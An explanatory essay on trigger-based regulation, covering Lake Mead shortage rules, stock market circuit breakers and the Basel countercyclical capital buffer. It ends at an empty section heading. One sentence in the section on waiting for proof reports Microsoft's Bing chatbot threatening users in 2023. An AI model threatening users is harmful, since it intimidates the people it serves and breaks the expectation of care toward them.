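# Trigger-based regulation: rules agreed in advance that take effect when a predefined indicator is reached

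## How a trigger rule works and why anyone would want one

A trigger rule is one that a legislature, a regulator or a group of parties adopts in advance, but that imposes few or no duties until someone observes a stated condition. Stock exchanges, bank supervisors and health authorities use such rules. US states have passed trigger laws on abortion, Medicaid and rent control (Financial Times, *How to legislate for AI in an age of uncertainty*). More recently, lawmakers and companies have tried trigger rules for pathogen research and AI models.

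The Colorado River has an unusually clear trigger rule. Lake Mead, the largest reservoir in the United States, supplies Arizona, California and Nevada, which in a normal year may use a combined 7.5 million acre-feet of river water. (An acre-foot covers an acre of land to a depth of one foot.) By 2007 eight years of drought had drained the river's reservoirs from 94 percent of capacity to 54 percent. No Secretary of the Interior had ever declared a shortage, and water users had no way of knowing when one might. The Department of the Interior's *Colorado River Interim Guidelines for Lower Basin Shortages* (2007) set out when a shortage would be declared. Each August the Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that runs the dams, projects the surface level of Lake Mead on 1 January. If the projection is 1,075 feet above sea level or lower, the three states get 7.167 million acre-feet for the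 year. Below 1,050 feet they get 7.083 million, and below 1,025 feet 7.0 million.

### The parts

The indicator is the quantity or event that somebody watches, here the projected lake level. The threshold is the value at which the rule takes effect, and Lake Mead has three. Somebody has to take the reading, here a federal bureau rather than the states that stand to lose water, and somebody has to decide that it counts, here the Secretary. The response is what the rule then requires, in this case smaller deliveries to Arizona and Nevada, while California's share stays fixed at 4.4 million acre-feet throughout. The release condition ends the response. At Lake Mead, an August projection above 1,075 feet restores the normal supply.

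The rule was not triggered for almost fourteen years. In August 2021 the Bureau of Reclamation projected a level of 1,065 feet for Lake Mead, according to Circle of Blue's *Shrinking Reservoirs Trigger Deeper Water Cuts for Lower Colorado River*, and the government declared a shortage. It was the first since the lake's construction in the 1930s, according to Axios' *First-ever federal water shortage declared for Lake Mead, triggering cuts*. The rule took effect again for 2026, as the bureau's *24-Month Study* (2026) records, by which time the states had added a drought contingency plan.

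Lake Mead kept falling anyway, and in the summer of 2026 both it and Lake Powell, the big reservoir upstream, hit record lows. For 2027 and 2028 the government dropped the graduated cuts and ordered a flat cut of 1.25 million acre-feet a year (Department of the Interior, *Interior Department Finalizes Plans for 2027-2028 Colorado River Operations*, 2026). That is two and a half times the deepest cut in the 2007 rule. A response can be too small even when the trigger fires on time and the parties obey it.

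The 2007 rule is close to a pure automatic trigger, one whose response follows from the reading alone. The Secretary signs the determination, but the text specifies what deliveries "shall" be at each level. A discretionary trigger leaves a person or body to decide whether the condition holds or whether to respond. The same document also contains a discretionary trigger, under which the Secretary "may" declare a surplus when users ask for water they had earlier saved and banked in the lake. The 2026 guidelines rely more on discretion, since their new elevation triggers start consultations about what else to do. Discretion lets officials ignore a silly reading, but it also exposes the rule to inaction bias, the tendency of officials not to act on a trigger because the downsides of acting are immediate and visible. Automatic triggers also involve some judgment, since the August projection depends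 on forecasts of inflow and water use that somebody has to make.

Indicators also differ in timing. A leading indicator changes before the harm becomes possible or occurs, and a lagging one changes only once the harm is under way. The lake level lags the drought but leads the harm the rule is meant to prevent, a reservoir too low to supply anyone. The unemployment rate is a lagging indicator of AI's effect on jobs. That may be good enough when the response is a benefit cheque that can go out a few months late, but a lagging indicator is no use against a harm that arrives all at once, such as an epidemic from an engineered pathogen. A rule for that kind of harm needs lead time, an interval between the threshold and the harm long enough for the response to work.

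### Two ways to be wrong

A trigger can fire when there is no hazard, which is a false alarm, or fail to fire when there is one, which is a missed alarm. Suppose a hazard arises in 10 percent of years, and the indicator crosses its threshold in 90 percent of hazard years and 10 percent of the others. The chance of a true alarm in a given year is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and the chance of a false alarm is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Half of all alarms are therefore false, even though the indicator is right in 90 percent of years. In a century one would expect nine true alarms, nine false alarms, and one missed alarm.

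Moving the threshold makes one error less likely and the other more likely. The middle row of the table shows the example above, and the other two rows use made-up but plausible figures for a threshold that is harder or easier to reach.

| Threshold | Fires in hazard years | Fires in other years | Missed alarms per century | False alarms per century | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
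| Hard to reach | 60% | 2% | 4 | 1.8 | 23% |
| Middle | 90% | 10% | 1 | 9 | 50% |
| Easy to reach | 99% | 30% | 0.1 | 27 | 73% |

The best row depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Moving from the hard threshold to the middle one avoids three missed alarms and adds 7.2 false ones, so it is worthwhile if a missed alarm does more than 2.4 times as much harm as a false one. Moving from the middle threshold to the easy one avoids only 0.9 more missed alarms and adds 18 false ones, so it is worthwhile only if the ratio is above 20. The right threshold therefore depends on the response as much as on the hazard. If the trigger only makes a company file a report, a false alarm does very little harm and the threshold can be low. If it closes a laboratory, the threshold has to be higher unless the hazard is very bad.

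The ratio of false alarms to true ones is worse for rare hazards. If the hazard occurs in one year out of a hundred and the middle indicator is just as accurate, it gives eleven false alarms for every true one. Officials who have been through several false alarms will hesitate at the next alarm. For a hazard that has never happened, the figures in the "hazard years" column can only be guesses.

### When the measure becomes a target

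The arithmetic works only if the indicator keeps behaving as it did before anyone attached a rule to it. Charles Goodhart, a British economist, noticed in the 1970s that this can fail, as he recounts in *Goodhart's law* (2018). To control inflation, central banks tended to target whichever measure of the money supply had shown the steadiest relationship with national income, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down. The oil shock and a property bust explained some of it, but the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once the authorities try to use it for control. He meant it as a joke and had limited evidence for it. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the idea its best-known form, roughly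 that a measure tends to stop measuring well once it is used as a target.

A threshold gives everyone the rule would bind a reason to avoid crossing it. They can do that by reducing the risk or by gaming the rule, which means changing the reading, or their behaviour near the threshold, without reducing the risk. Lake Mead's level is hard to game because the states can raise it only by leaving water in the lake. Most indicators are less direct. They are easily measured proxies for the risk, and the party the rule would bind often reports them. Goodhart adds that the authorities also want to look successful, and may tolerate a manipulated figure so that they can say they hit the target.

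### Agreeing before the event

Trigger rules misfire, then, and people game them. The case for having them anyway rests on what legislatures do without them.

In the United States, at least, legislators mostly wait until after a disaster to act. *Legislating for the Future* (Gould and Van Loo, 2025) uses financial crises to explain why. The costs of preventive law fall immediately on a few large firms that can organise against it, while the benefits are spread thinly over the public, arrive later and are hard to trace to the law. Congress acts when a crisis briefly overcomes these obstacles, and then stops. Kamin's *Legislating for Good Times and Bad* describes the same pattern, with major policy changes giving way to periods of stasis. If Congress acts that rarely, it makes sense to write the rules for later stages at the same time. *Dynamic Legislation* (Kysar, 2019) uses its title as the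 name for statutes that update themselves without a further vote. One of its examples is a proposal to shrink a set of tax cuts automatically if the economy failed to grow enough.

The second argument for triggers is that people who disagree about a risk can still agree on a rule. Gould and Van Loo observe that members of Congress may differ over whether AI will destroy jobs and still agree on what should happen if unemployment rises above a given rate. Someone who thinks the hazard is imaginary expects the rule never to take effect, and someone who fears it gets protection without first having to win the argument. A writer at Transformer, a publication on AI policy, makes the same case for if-then commitments, in which AI companies pledge to add safeguards once a model shows a stated ability. Some of the disagreement moves to the choice of threshold, though, where the sceptic has a strong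 incentive to hold out for one that is nearly impossible to reach.

The Colorado River offers some evidence that it is easier to agree on how to divide a loss early, when it may never come. In 2007, with the reservoirs half full and no shortage yet on record, the seven states that share the river reached a consensus, and Arizona and Nevada agreed on how to split cuts that were still fourteen years away. In 2026, with the reservoirs at record lows and the old guidelines about to expire, three years of talks had produced no seven-state deal, and the federal government issued two-year rules that leave room for such a deal. The comparison is imperfect because the cuts at stake were much larger by then.

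Gould and Van Loo are not very worried about badly set triggers. If a trigger is too weak, they argue, the response without it would probably have been weaker still. If it is too harsh, Congress is well placed to soften it, because industry will ask. But industry can also press Congress to weaken a well-set trigger. In 2018, after heavy lobbying by midsized banks, Congress loosened its post-crisis banking rules for all but the very largest institutions. It could do the same to a dormant rule, especially just before the rule would start to cost somebody money.

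Delay matters more where AI is speeding up the science. The Transformer writer supposes that a law begun only after a model crosses a danger threshold might take another 24 months. Faster research doesn't shorten that lag, so if AI doubles the pace of work in a field, two years of legislating gives the field time to produce what used to be four years of results.

In *Adaptive AI Laws*, a commentary in the digest of the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, Skladany proposes that legislatures write the whole sequence of rules now. The statutes would combine triggers with sliding scales, which tighten a duty as the indicator rises, and decision trees, which set opposite policies for opposite outcomes. If AI eliminates jobs, extra unemployment benefits and higher taxes on the rich take effect; if it creates them, workers get better sick leave and companies lose subsidies. He expects such laws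 to catch problems while they are small, make politicians think through scenarios they would rather put off, and tell AI companies in advance what is coming. He thinks company pledges can't do this because they don't bind every company, carry no penalties and leave private firms to decide what is safe enough.

The weakness of his proposals is that he mostly leaves the thresholds unspecified. For example, he writes that it might be prudent to ban, "after a certain point", AI systems that both design new biological agents and build them through laboratory robotics with no scientist in between. The hard part of writing such a rule is deciding what that point is and who would measure it.

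### Waiting for proof

The main objection to triggers is that they delay action until there is proof of harm, which may come too late or never. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) direct this objection at politicians and researchers who want strong evidence of harm before they regulate AI, but it applies equally to triggers. They argue that evidence doesn't accumulate neutrally. Companies disclose what suits them. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot began threatening users in 2023, the company patched it and never published a report on what had gone wrong. Some harms are hard to measure in a laboratory, so fewer people study them. Others have no precedent, so a clean record proves little. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine times before it exploded in 1986. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies also spent decades asking for more research to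 delay regulation.

Casper and colleagues respond by separating two kinds of regulation. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, while process rules govern how they go about it. In food regulation, an ingredient ban is substantive and a nutrition label requirement is a process rule. Thin evidence can be a fair reason to postpone substantive rules, but it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner. The paper lists fifteen process goals, including registering advanced models with a public body, assessing their risks, letting outsiders assess them too, and reporting serious incidents. None of these has to wait for a sign of danger. Some could start at a crude size threshold, such as what a model cost to build, because a false alarm would only mean that a company did unnecessary paperwork. This is the trigger in the bottom row of the table, paired with a response light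 enough to justify it.

The reply seems right as far as it goes, and duties to test and report also support triggers in a way that Casper and colleagues don't dwell on, since without them there may be no measurement of the indicator. But registration and reports don't stop anything. Someone eventually has to set the threshold for the burdensome response, and there is a respectable case for not doing so yet. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, warn that specific rules for the most advanced AI systems can go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking. They would start mostly with broad principles, have regulators watch closely how companies apply them, and add detail as the regulators learn.

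The danger in that sequence is that the detail never comes. Congress once addressed this problem with a different sort of trigger, a missed deadline. The Environmental Protection Agency kept missing deadlines for its hazardous waste rules, partly because industry lawsuits slowed it down. Congress provided that a tough default rule would take effect if the agency was late, and a stricter one if it missed a final deadline. Delay now hurt the companies that had helped cause it. According to Gould and Van Loo, the lawsuits fell off and the agency met its deadlines.

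## Stock market circuit breakers

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of thirty large American companies, fell 22.6 percent. American exchanges had no common rule for stopping trade in a crash, but trading in many shares stopped anyway because buyers disappeared and order systems could not cope. President Reagan appointed a commission under Nicholas Brady to find out what had gone wrong. Its report (Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms, 1988) called these breakdowns "ad hoc circuit breakers". It argued that a crashing market would stop one way or another, so it was "far better to design and implement coherent, coordinated circuit breaker mechanisms in advance". The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator, approved the first such rule a year to the day after the crash.

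### The American rule today

The indicator is the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies, compared with its value at the previous day's close. Regular trading runs from 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m., and NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024) gives these thresholds and responses:

| Fall from previous close | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | Trading stops for at least 15 minutes | No halt |
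| 13% | Trading stops for at least 15 minutes | No halt |
| 20% | Trading stops for the rest of the day | Trading stops for the rest of the day |

If the index closed at 6,000 yesterday, today's thresholds are 5,580, 5,220 and 4,800. The 7 and 13 percent thresholds can each halt trading only once a day. If the market reopens after a 7 percent fall and then drops to 12 percent below yesterday's close, trading continues.

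The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which exchanges and trading firms wrote at the SEC's request, describes how a trading halt works. Before the market opens, the computer system that pools prices from all the exchanges calculates the three thresholds. From 9:30 it checks the index every second. When the index has fallen 7 percent, the system sends a message and each exchange stops trading in the shares listed on it. Options markets stop too. After fifteen minutes the exchanges hold reopening auctions, which gather the waiting buy and sell orders and match them at a single price.

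The circuit breaker triggers automatically, with almost no human judgment, and trading resumes at a set time. The exception is the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), where traders buy and sell futures on the index. At the time of the report, its staff stopped trading by hand after hearing on a conference call that the breaker had been triggered, which took about a minute.

### Thirty years of moving the thresholds

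The 1988 rule set its thresholds in Dow points. A fall of 250 points stopped trading for an hour, and a fall of 400 points stopped it for two. Those falls equaled 12 and 19 percent at the time, but the percentages shrank as the Dow rose. In January 1997 the exchanges raised the thresholds to 350 and 550 points, but by October a 350-point fall was only 4.5 percent.

The rule took effect for the first time on 27 October 1997. The Dow reached the 350-point threshold at 2:36 p.m., and trading halted for half an hour. After it resumed, the index fell another 200 points, which closed the market for the day. SEC staff regarded this as a false alarm. The Dow had fallen by at least 4.5 percent on eleven earlier days since 1945, and they saw little sign that buyers were running out. Many people in the industry also suspected that the second threshold had encouraged selling after the market reopened,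 because it was so close to the first and triggered an early close.

The exchanges switched to percentage thresholds in 1998 and set them high, at 10, 20 and 30 percent. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, the Dow fell about 9 percent between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m. and rebounded within minutes, while some shares traded for a penny. The fall was too small to trigger a halt, and even a 10 percent fall would not have stopped trading, because the lowest threshold stopped applying at 2:30 p.m. The present thresholds date from 2012 and are, as the MWCB Working Group more or less acknowledges, a compromise between thresholds that were too low and thresholds that were too high. Since 1962 the S&P 500 had fallen 7 percent below the previous close on only 16 days, four of them in March 2020.

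A threshold that suits one market may not suit another. *How midterm stock market rout compares with previous crashes* (Stevenson, 2026) reports that the S&P 500 closed down 4.36 percent on 5 November 2026, well short of the first American threshold. The next morning the sell-off in technology shares reached Seoul, and South Korea's exchange stopped trading three minutes after the open. It was the exchange's tenth circuit breaker of the year, according to *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (The Korea Times, 2026). The Korean thresholds are looser than the American ones, at 8, 15 and 20 percent, and the index has to stay below the first for a full minute before trading stops. *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (Xinhua, 2026) describes a July halt driven by the country's two big chipmakers, with Samsung Electronics down 9 percent and SK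 hynix down 11.

South Korea also has a milder trigger called the sidecar, which suspends computerised program trading for five minutes when index futures move sharply. By 30 July 2026 it had fired 43 times that year on the main Korean market, compared with 26 times during the 2008 financial crisis (Lee, 2026, *Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high*). Shares often kept falling until the full circuit breaker halted trading. On 15 October the secondary market had both a sidecar and a circuit breaker, and the next day it rebounded fast enough to set off another sidecar. A trigger that fires this often may still help, but it is no longer a sign that something unusual is happening.

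### March 2020

The 2012 American rule first halted trading during the COVID-19 pandemic. It did so four times in eight trading days, each time at the 7 percent threshold.

| Date | Time of halt | Lowest point that day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m. | −12.2% | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

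On 16 March the index crossed the threshold one second after the opening bell, before most of its shares had started trading.

The rule worked mechanically. The exchanges stopped trading in more than 9,000 securities on time, and every S&P 500 stock was trading again within fifteen minutes of the end of each halt. This was partly because the industry practices with four tests a year.

It is harder to establish whether the halts calmed anyone. The MWCB Working Group concluded that they appeared to, mainly because prices varied less from second to second after trading resumed. However, its summary is more favorable than its data. According to the summary, volatility settled at levels like those of January 2020, before the panic. In the detailed analysis, only exchange-traded funds came close to that, while ordinary shares settled at the level of the other turbulent days that spring. The group's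 members also had an interest in the answer, since they came from the exchanges that run the rule and from firms such as BlackRock and Citadel Securities.

Outside researchers got mixed results. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* uses a difference-in-differences method, which compares how one group changed with how a comparison group changed over the same period. It found that just after reopening, share prices were more volatile and the gap between buying and selling prices was wider. But trading volume also rose, especially purchases of the shares that had fallen furthest, and the paper argues that the halts helped on balance. *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility* (2022), from the World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' trade group, is more positive. It found that after the halts, on average, returns steadied,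 trading got cheaper and selling pressure eased.

MIT Sloan reports that Hui Chen, a finance professor there, has questioned whether it made sense to keep pausing a market that was absorbing a real economic shock. The halts didn't stop the fall, since the index closed down more than 7 percent on three of the four days, but they were designed only to keep it orderly. The evidence that they did is decent but not strong, because nobody can observe the same mornings without a halt.

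### The magnet effect

A threshold can change behaviour before it is reached. Suppose trading halts when the index falls 7 percent. The index is already down 6 percent, and an investor needs to raise cash today. She would like to wait an hour to see whether prices recover, but she may not be able to sell by then, so she sells now. If enough people reason this way, their selling pushes the loss to 7 percent and triggers the halt they feared. Economists call this the magnet effect. In a 1994 model by the finance professor Avanidhar Subrahmanyam, traders who fear a halt trade earlier, which makes prices more volatile and the halt more likely.

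Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, reach a similar result by a different method. Their model has optimists, who borrow to buy shares, and pessimists, who lend to them. In an open market the optimists can sell gradually as prices fall, so their debts never outgrow their wealth. They can't sell during a halt, and a big enough drop at the reopening would ruin them, so they must pay off their loans before the halt begins. The pessimists will buy their shares only at a lower price. As the market nears the threshold, volatility rises sharply, which in itself makes the market more likely to reach it. Chen and colleagues report that market data fit the model's predictions.

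The best-known case is China's circuit breaker, which took effect at the start of January 2016. It was based on the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies on the Shanghai and Shenzhen exchanges. A 5 percent fall stopped trading for fifteen minutes, and a 7 percent fall closed the market for the day. On Monday 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, the index fell 5 percent in the early afternoon, then reached 7 percent within minutes of trading resuming. On Thursday 7 January, it passed both thresholds in the first half hour, including the fifteen-minute halt. The China Securities Regulatory Commission suspended the rule that evening, after four trading days.

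*Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concludes that the halts failed to steady the market, delayed price adjustment and added to volatility. The magnet effect probably played a part, because the second threshold was only two percentage points below the first and investors who were slow to sell could not trade for the rest of the day. People in the American industry had blamed the same arrangement in 1997. Falls of that size were also not very rare in China, where the index had dropped more than 7 percent on several days in the summer of 2015. But investors had other reasons to sell that week, including a weakening currency and the approaching end of a ban on sales by large shareholders. Chinese shares had more bad days later in January, when no circuit breaker was in force.

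The American evidence, by contrast, points against a magnet effect. The World Federation of Exchanges found that traders held back from aggressive trading just before the March 2020 halts, whereas a magnet effect would have made them rush to trade. The MWCB Working Group adds that the index fell by up to 6.07 percent on 11 March without reaching the 7 percent threshold, and by up to 12.18 percent on 16 March without reaching the 13 percent threshold. But this evidence is weak. Before each of the three early-morning halts, index futures had already fallen overnight as far as the rules allowed, so a large drop at the opening was almost inevitable. Only the 18 March halt had a normal run-up, with the market falling for two hours before it hit 7 percent.

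The magnet effect in these cases probably depends on what investors lose by being late. A fifteen-minute halt is a nuisance, but a halt for the rest of the day can ruin an investor who has borrowed. The pull is therefore likely to be strongest near the 20 percent threshold, the only American one that closes the market for the day, but the Working Group had no data on how markets behave there. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* proposes triggering the halt when volatility, rather than price, reaches a set level. Sellers would then have no particular price to sell ahead of, but the rule would be harder for investors to follow.

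### Hundreds of halts at once

The flash crash led to a separate set of triggers for individual shares. Each share has a band around its recent average price. For most large companies in 2015, the band was 5 percent either way for most of the day and 10 percent near the open and the close (NYSE, 2015). If the price stays at the edge of the band for fifteen seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes.

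On 24 August 2015, after a plunge in Chinese shares, American markets opened sharply lower. SEC staff later counted 1,278 pauses that day in 471 securities, most of them in exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares and trade like a single share. Dealers normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its basket by trading one against the other. That morning many of the underlying shares had not opened or were paused, so dealers could not tell what the funds were worth and stopped bidding. The funds fell through their price bands, paused, reopened with few buyers and paused again. The triggers were reasonable for a single share in trouble, but each pause also removed a price that people needed to trade other securities.

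Meanwhile, the market-wide breaker did not trigger, and its indicator, the S&P 500, understated the fall. At the time, the company that publishes the index calculated it from prices on each share's home exchange, using the previous day's close for any share that had not opened there. The company has since switched to prices from all exchanges.

Exchanges have also changed how shares reopen. If buyers and sellers can't agree on a price within a set range, some exchanges now widen the range and wait another five minutes. In March 2020, exchange-traded products that reopened this way were less likely to pause again soon afterwards, according to the MWCB Working Group.

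### Why this is the easiest case

Few hazards have an indicator as good as a stock index. Share prices are public, the index updates every second, and anyone can check it. No single firm controls it, and the firms that would lose business during a halt don't report its value. Manipulating it would require moving the prices of hundreds of companies at once. The Working Group rejected using a single fund or futures contract instead, partly because its price would be easier to move. In December 2020, a burst of orders moved the price of the largest S&P 500 fund from about $365 to $378 and back in less than a second.

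A private company, S&P Dow Jones Indices, calculates the index that triggers the circuit breakers, with little regulatory oversight. In 2021 the Working Group called the lack of a fully independent backup "a single point of failure", and the company said it would set one up.

The indicator is also very close to the harm. A falling price is part of a market crash, whereas the size of an AI model is only a proxy for what the model could help someone do. The indicator does lag, because the market has already dropped 7 percent when the rule takes effect, but the fifteen-minute halt is meant to prevent the disorder that might follow, and it can come in time to do that.

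An unnecessary halt also causes little disruption. At the 7 percent threshold, it takes up less than 4 percent of the 390-minute trading day, and investors can trade again the same day. Regulators could therefore try thresholds and replace those that failed. Even so, the United States took 24 years to settle on its present thresholds, and did so only after the earlier ones failed to trigger a halt when one was needed. China abandoned its circuit breaker after four days.

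## The countercyclical capital buffer for banks

The countercyclical capital buffer makes banks hold more capital when lending has grown unusually fast. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and regulators that sets international standards, included it in Basel III, its 2010 package of reforms. After the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, bank regulators wanted a rule that would take effect years before a crash, while banks were still making money, unlike a circuit breaker, which takes effect after prices have fallen.

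A bank's capital is the part of its funding that comes from its owners rather than from depositors and lenders, so it absorbs losses first. Regulators measure it against risk-weighted assets, a total that counts risky loans more heavily than safe ones. Under Basel III a bank needs high-quality capital worth at least 4.5 percent of that total, plus a standing buffer of 2.5 percent. The countercyclical buffer is added to these requirements and normally ranges from 0 to 2.5 percent.

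Suppose a bank has 100 of risk-weighted assets, 8 of capital and a total requirement of 8 percent. It loses 2 in a recession. At 8 percent, the remaining 6 supports only 75 of assets, so unless the bank raises new capital it has to cut its lending by nearly a quarter, just when its customers are short of money. If regulators lower the requirement to 6 percent, it can go on lending. According to the Basel Committee's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010), the buffer's main aim is to keep credit available in this way, and slowing the boom by making credit more expensive is a welcome side effect. Unlike rules for individual weak banks, the buffer applies to every bank that lends in the country, whether or not it contributed to the boom.

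### From credit to a buffer

The Basel guide turns national statistics into a suggested buffer in three steps. The first step divides credit by gross domestic product (GDP). Credit means everything that households and non-financial companies owe, whoever lent it, so a bank can't lower the ratio by transferring its loans to an investment fund.

The second step compares the ratio with its own long-run trend, because in most countries credit has grown faster than the economy for decades without causing a crisis. The guide draws the trend with a Hodrick-Prescott filter, a standard tool in economics. If y is the credit-to-GDP ratio and g the trend, the filter picks the values of g that minimise

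Σ (yₜ − gₜ)² + λ Σ [(gₜ − gₜ₋₁) − (gₜ₋₁ − gₜ₋₂)]²

The first sum penalises the trend for straying from the data, and the second penalises it for bending. The smoothing parameter λ sets the balance between them. When λ is zero, the trend matches the data exactly, and as λ becomes very large, the trend approaches a straight line. Economists who study ordinary business cycles with quarterly data use 1,600. The Basel guide's value is based on the assumption that credit cycles last four times as long. The usual conversion multiplies λ by the fourth power of that ratio, which gives 1,600 × 256 = 409,600, rounded in the guide to 400,000. The filter is one-sided, so the trend for any quarter uses only data up to that quarter, as an official at the time would have had to.

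The difference between the ratio and the trend is the credit-to-GDP gap, in percentage points, and it is the rule's indicator. The third step converts it into a buffer. Below a gap of 2 the buffer is zero, and above 10 it is 2.5 percent of risk-weighted assets. In between it rises in a straight line:

buffer = 2.5 × (gap − 2) / 8

A gap of 6 points is halfway between the thresholds and gives a buffer of 2.5 × 4/8 = 1.25 percent. A bank with £100 billion of risk-weighted assets would need another £1.25 billion of capital.

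The last column applies the formula to the Basel Committee's figures for the United Kingdom, to show what the guide would have recommended before and during the financial crisis had the guide existed then.

| Quarter | Credit as % of GDP | Trend | Gap | Buffer under the guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004, third | 125.4 | 122.6 | 2.8 | 0.25% |
| 2006, first | 134.3 | 128.1 | 6.2 | 1.31% |
| 2007, first | 143.6 | 133.3 | 10.3 | 2.5% |
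| 2007, third | 150.3 | 136.3 | 14.0 | 2.5% |
| 2009, first | 171.3 | 147.5 | 23.8 | 2.5% |

The credit-to-GDP gap passed 2 percentage points three years before the British banking crisis began in the third quarter of 2007. That was early enough to be useful, since banks normally get up to a year's notice of a buffer increase. But the gap was still widening in early 2009, well into the crisis, because GDP was falling and credit hadn't yet shrunk. A buffer that followed the formula would have stayed at its maximum when banks most needed relief.

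### Choosing the indicator

The research behind this choice came largely from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks and hosts the Basel Committee. Drehmann, Borio and Tsatsaronis (2011), in *Anchoring countercyclical capital buffers*, compared candidate indicators using data on 36 countries and 49 banking crises. They argued that an indicator can detect a build-up of weakness but not the event that sets off the crisis, so they didn't try to predict the exact date and counted a signal as correct if a crisis followed within three years.

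They ranked the indicators by noise-to-signal ratio, which is the share of quiet periods in which the indicator gives a false signal divided by the share of crises that it signals in advance. An indicator that gives a signal in 11 percent of quiet periods and before 67 percent of crises has a ratio of 11/67, or 16 percent. A useless indicator, which gives a signal as often in quiet periods as before crises, has a ratio of 100 percent.

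On its own the ratio rewards thresholds that are too hard to reach. With a threshold of 14 points, the credit gap's ratio is only 13 percent, but it catches just 42 percent of crises. Drehmann and colleagues therefore looked for the lowest ratio among thresholds that caught at least two thirds of crises. These are some of the results:

| Indicator | Crises caught | False signals in quiet periods | Noise-to-signal ratio |
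|---|---|---|---|
| Credit-to-GDP gap | 67% | 11% | 16% |
| Credit growth minus GDP growth | 69% | 16% | 23% |
| Growth in property prices | 68% | 20% | 30% |
| Credit growth | 67% | 22% | 33% |
| GDP growth | 90% | 54% | 60% |
| Bank profits | 71% | 57% | 79% |

The credit gap clearly performed best, but its ratio of 16 percent still means about one false signal for every true one, because crises were rare. They occurred about once every 20 to 25 years in the sample, so roughly one calendar quarter in seven or eight fell in the three years before a crisis. Drehmann and colleagues point out that some of the false signals simply came early, more than three years before a crisis, and that others preceded serious trouble at banks that stopped short of a crisis.

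The 16 percent also applies to a threshold of 10 points, where the guide sets the buffer at its maximum. At 2 points, where the guide starts, the gap catches 89 percent of crises but gives false signals in 38 percent of quiet periods, so the ratio of false signals to crises caught is 43 percent. This is tolerable because the buffer rises gradually with the gap. A gap just over 2 points is weak evidence, but it requires almost no extra capital from banks.

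Another criterion was that the indicator be hard for banks to manipulate. A single bank has little influence over a country's total credit. Banks have some control over when they report losses, however, and Libor, then a benchmark for what banks pay to borrow from each other, was based on a survey of the banks themselves.

The credit-to-GDP gap misses crises that come from abroad. In the year before German banks got into trouble in 2007, Germany's gap averaged 11 points below zero. Credit at home was sluggish, but the banks had lent heavily in other countries. Basel III partly addresses this by setting each bank's buffer at a weighted average of the buffers in the countries where it lends, and by requiring regulators to apply each other's buffers, up to 2.5 percent, to their own banks. This helps only if the country with the boom has raised its buffer.

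Drehmann and colleagues found no good indicator for when to release the buffer. A drop in credit growth to below 8 percent gave few false signals, but it marked the onset of only 43 percent of crises. The extra interest that companies pay to borrow compared with governments rose sharply in three of the four crises with data, but it rose about as often when there was no crisis. The Basel guidance therefore leaves the release to judgment. It recommends that officials act promptly and tell banks how long the cut will last, since a bank that expects the requirement back next quarter won't use the freed capital to lend. A cut takes effect at once, while an increase can take a year.

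### Trouble with the trend

*The unreliability of credit-to-GDP ratio gaps in real-time* (Edge and Meisenzahl, 2011) compares the US gap as first calculated with the gap for the same quarter calculated later with more data. The revisions were as large as the gap itself. Revisions to the underlying statistics explained little of this. The main cause was the estimated trend, which is least reliable at the end of a series because the filter can't yet distinguish a lasting rise in credit from a bubble. Regulators always have to make decisions using these end-of-series estimates.

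The BIS tests already accounted for this, however, because they used the one-sided trend. The 16 percent therefore describes the gap that officials would have seen at the time, including any errors in estimating the long-run trend. If that early reading predicts crises, it matters little that economists later draw a different trend. This is a good reply for the crises in the sample, but the gap may not predict crises in a country whose credit market is changing in ways the sample didn't include. The Basel Committee itself asks officials to form their own view of what level of credit is sustainable.

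Another objection is that the gap can rise in a recession simply because GDP has fallen, so a mechanical rule would tighten at the worst moment. Under the Basel guidance, officials should disregard such a rise. The economist James Hamilton has argued that the filter used to estimate the trend creates patterns that aren't in the data, and has proposed a different method. BIS researchers tested his method and found it no better for this purpose, according to Döme and Sigmund (2025), in *From Official Guidelines to Practice*. Gonzalez, Marinho and Lima (2017) tested measures based on the growth of credit relative to GDP in 34 countries, and found some with lower noise-to-signal ratios than the gap. A BIS article, *The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers*, accepts that many of the criticisms have merit and makes the more modest claim that the gap is a robust single indicator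 across many countries and crises.

The most damaging problem appeared after the crisis. A long boom pulls up the trend, so when credit then falls, the ratio drops far below the trend and stays there. In early 2007 a British ratio of 143.6 was enough for the full buffer. By the second quarter of 2009 the trend had climbed to 149.7, so the same ratio would have been six points below it. A new boom could have gone a long way before the indicator showed it. *Rethinking Macroprudential Capital Buffers* (Miettinen and Nier, 2025), a paper from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), attributes much of the buffer's limited use to these long negative readings. Some 85 jurisdictions had set up the buffer since 2016, but only 17 countries had raised it above zero when COVID-19 arrived.

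### Guided discretion

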